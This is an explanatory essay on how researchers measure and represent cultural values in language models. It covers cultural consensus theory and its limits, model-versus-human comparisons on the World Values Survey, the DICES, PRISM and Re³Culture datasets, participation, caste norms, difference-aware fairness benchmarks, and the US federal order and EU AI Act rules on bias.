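The method does not work for every topic. In Guatemala, informants classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold remedies. The theory requires one dominant pattern of agreement. On contagion, one pattern explained 69% of the variation in agreement and the next only 8%. On remedies, the two strongest patterns explained 23% and 20%. Romney and colleagues wondered whether there were two cultures of hot and cold, but even the 12 informants who seemed most alike had no coherent set of answers. There was apparently no shared belief about remedies, so interviewing more people would not have produced a correct answer.

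A less obvious failure occurs when two groups agree about most things. Suppose 70% of a large sample belongs to one group and 30% to another. Everyone knows 80% of their own group's answers, but the groups' answers differ on a quarter of the yes-or-no questions.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Real knowledge of own group's answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement with a member of own group | 82% | 82% |
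| Agreement with a member of the other group | 66% | 66% |
| Competence the method would estimate | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The data here would pass the usual check for a single culture, because the main pattern would be about four times as strong as the next and everyone would fit it to some degree. The method would then count the majority's answers to the disputed questions as correct and rate the minority as ignorant, although its members know their own customs just as well.

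According to *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), some later versions of the theory allow for more than one set of correct answers. These versions can reveal a split that the original method hides, but they can't determine which side a chatbot should take.

### Consensus theory applied to language models

In August 2026, Pothugunta and Lalor, in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare people with ten models on the World Values Survey. The models, mostly open ones plus GPT-4o, answered as people from each of ten countries. The researchers compared the models' consensus with people's, and how strong each was. They measured strength as the share of variation in agreement that one pattern explains. These are averages for the five countries they classed as having a single culture, including Japan and Germany.

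| Topic | Questions on which the two consensus answers matched | Strength of models' consensus minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.121 |
| Religious values | 80% | +0.176 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.150 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.305 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave people's typical answer but agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, the models agreed strongly on answers that often differed from people's. On happiness, people agreed more than the models did. A test that compared only average answers would not distinguish a country where nearly everyone holds a view from one where a slim majority does.

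The models' extra agreement is partly unsurprising, because the theory assumes independent respondents, while several models come from the same families and each answered six versions of the prompt. Pothugunta and Lalor also ignore the sign of a respondent's score, so someone who consistently contradicts the consensus could count as competent. In the original theory, negative scores are a warning that the method doesn't apply.

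A deeper problem is that the word "competence" doesn't suit opinions, because a German who is unusually worried about technology has not misunderstood German culture. Pothugunta and Lalor accept this and warn that a high score means closeness to the majority, not better cultural knowledge.

### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Another approach is to keep everyone's answers. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, records individual safety ratings of chatbot conversations, along with the raters' backgrounds. In one part, more than 100 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. Researchers can see whether an overall rating hides a split between, say, younger and older people. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their profiles and their own conversations with models.

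However, a person's choice of one answer over another doesn't show why they preferred it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the written feedback in PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of it mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A model trained on these choices might learn to write more useful answers without learning much about anyone's values.

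Their own dataset, Re³Culture, which appeared in October 2026, collects the values directly from more than 700 people, with at least 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants choose realistic questions that they consider important and distinctive in their culture. They rank the values relevant to each question, write an answer, and list responses to avoid. They do this both from their own perspective and according to what they think their community expects.

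Separating people's own views from what they think their community expects matters because a person can report a custom accurately and still reject it. When models simulated community members, their answers were generally closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own views. The answers also matched adults under 45 better than older people.

People can also give the same answer for different reasons. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second stressed public order. They might disagree about a true report that caused a panic, but no one could learn this from a dataset that kept only their answers.

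On a standard values questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures. Small groups have noisier averages, which could inflate the within-culture figure. But random subsets of participants matched the full sample better than demographic groups did, so much of the difference is probably real. Measuring this diversity makes a stronger case against treating countries as cultures than just noting that countries are diverse.

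The questionnaire predicted which of two values a participant would rank higher in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measurement error may explain part of this poor result, since a language model translated the values people chose into the questionnaire's categories.

Re³Culture also has gaps. Language models filtered the candidate questions and kept those on which they predicted cultures would differ, so the questions can't show how often cultures differ overall. Participants had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which excludes many people who never use one but may be affected by its decisions. Re³Culture keeps 150 people's answers, but a developer must still decide what a chatbot should say when those answers conflict.

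### Who gets asked, and what they can change

Critics of participation doubt that consulting people gives them much influence. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. Birhane and colleagues (2022) worry in *Power to the People?* that companies will co-opt participation for their own ends.

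Critics often complain that a few participants can't speak for a group. Whether this matters depends on what researchers want to learn. One Iranian can point out that a model has misread a polite refusal, and nine knowledgeable people may be enough to establish that a custom is widely shared. But nine people can't show what share of Iranians find the custom tiresome, or speak for those who do. That requires a much larger sample, chosen to include groups likely to disagree.

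Organizations may also pick people who will agree with them. Paying participants and recruiting through local groups brings in more people, but a company can still choose a friendly local group. It would be better for an outside body to select participants, partly at random, and publish how many people refused. Random selection would include few members of a small minority, so the organizers would need to recruit more of them deliberately.

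The hardest objection to answer is that the people consulted may have no power. A developer can hold workshops and then ignore what participants say. Even well-meant projects can fail to act on advice. The Samiksha pilot, for example, could not test whether a chatbot asks for missing details. Developers could publish each recommendation with what they did about it, which would make ignoring advice more embarrassing, though still possible. Participants would have real power if they could remove a question, change a passing score or delay a release.

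Communities can also run projects themselves. Birhane and colleagues discuss the Māori effort to keep control of data in their own language, which included turning down outside companies that wanted the recordings. Running a project gives a community far more power than attending a company's workshop. But it takes money and technical skill that many communities lack, and the community's leaders may not represent all its members either.

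### Local norms that disadvantage some members

Giving a community real power raises a question of principle, because its norms may harm some of its members. Suppose a host in an Indian village asks a chatbot to plan a wedding meal where Dalits, whom the caste system has treated as untouchable, sit apart from the other guests. If most of the villagers rating the plan belong to higher castes, a plan that seats everyone together might score lower for cultural fit.

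The case for following local norms is that outsiders have often judged other people's customs badly. In 1947, the American Anthropological Association's executive board warned the United Nations against a declaration of human rights that reflected only Western values. A chatbot that corrected users' customs would apply a few companies' judgment in millions of homes. It could also misjudge a custom because it had missed its meaning.

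The opposing view is that some rights belong to everyone, whatever their neighbors think. Otherwise, the people who benefit from a norm get to define the culture. The anthropologists' association itself adopted a declaration supporting human rights in 1999.

In this example, the appeal to local culture is weak even on its own terms. India's constitution abolishes untouchability and forbids its practice. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the committee that drafted it, was born into a caste treated as untouchable. Dalits belong to the village too, so a standard that excludes their objections does not represent the village. A researcher who applied consensus theory carelessly would make this worse, because Dalits who rejected the seating plan would look less competent in their own culture and their answers would get less weight.

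Marriage is a harder case. Many Indian families look for a spouse within their caste, and a user might ask a chatbot for help writing an advertisement that says so. Refusing would interfere in a personal and lawful choice, but writing thousands of these advertisements would help keep castes apart. One reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to write what the user asks but never suggest a caste preference itself.

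More generally, a model can explain a norm to anyone and follow it when users apply it to themselves, but should be much slower to help them impose it on others. This rule is less helpful when a young woman says she wants her family to choose her husband, because she may mean it or may have little choice. Assuming she is being coerced would insult her if she isn't, but taking her at her word could leave her without help if she is.

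### Identical treatment or relevant differences

People also disagree about what fairness requires. Some think a model is fair if changing a person's race, gender or religion never changes its answer. Others think fairness sometimes depends on recognizing a difference between groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognize such differences "difference awareness". They found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks rewarded identical treatment.

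That standard can produce absurd answers. Wang and colleagues report that Google's Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. It can also produce bad legal advice. In one of their questions, a shop forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious dress, so the shop may ban a baseball cap but not a hijab.

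They wrote eight tests, each with 1,000 questions where groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should not. If $A$ is the number of relevant differences a model correctly identifies and $F$ is the number of times it treats groups differently when it shouldn't, the two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1{,}000} \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + F}$$

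A model that identifies 700 of 1,000 real differences and reports 100 false ones scores 0.70 on difference awareness and 0.875 on contextual awareness. Both scores are necessary because a model can have perfect contextual awareness by reporting only ten differences, all of them real, or perfect difference awareness by reporting a difference everywhere.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored nearly perfectly on two existing fairness tests, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on these new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness. After being told this, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation wrongly said that neither sex was.

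The models dated from 2024, but a newer study suggests the problem persists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on four of the eight tests. They argue that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. Of five methods, asking a model to decide whether a difference mattered before it answered produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

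This shows that prompting can make answers more difference-aware, but not that it makes them better overall. The measure of difference awareness covers only questions where a difference is supposed to matter, and Wang and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging it could make models draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

More seriously, all four of these tests depend on values. One has questions about whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black or White Americans in an occupation. For college teachers, where Black Americans are underrepresented, the correct answer in the key is to increase the number of Black teachers. For sewing machine operators, it is "neither". Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer "neither" both times and score zero for difference awareness on the first question, without getting any fact wrong.

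Wang and colleagues separate tests of fact from tests of values, advise against averaging them, and say that users with other values may prefer other tests. Defenders of identical treatment can also argue that their rule is easy to check and doesn't require trusting a model to decide which differences matter, a decision that prejudiced people have often made badly. Identical treatment therefore seems a sensible default for choosing between job applicants, but it is a poor rule for questions about law, religion or medicine, where the right answer may depend on the group.

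### American and European rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the models must answer factual questions truthfully and not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

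The order is still in effect. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language for carrying it out, along with a White House budget office memo on the same principles. Compliance is mandatory, though buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

The order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, and Wang and colleagues mention a similar failure, Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis. The order attributes the failure to ideology, while the researchers attribute it to an inability to tell when group differences matter. By either standard, a model should state correctly that the US military draft has applied only to men. The two standards would probably differ on a model that recommended affirmative action by default.

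The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates systems according to their use, including private use. For high-risk uses such as hiring, Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the geographical and social setting where people will use the system. A résumé screener trained on American applicants might therefore need further work before a Polish employer could use it.

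The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

Article 10 also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Even a developer who wants a system to ignore ethnicity may need to know applicants' ethnicity to check that it does. The US order has no comparable duty to test for discrimination. It also doesn't cover a private employer's résumé screener, although other US anti-discrimination laws apply to the employer.
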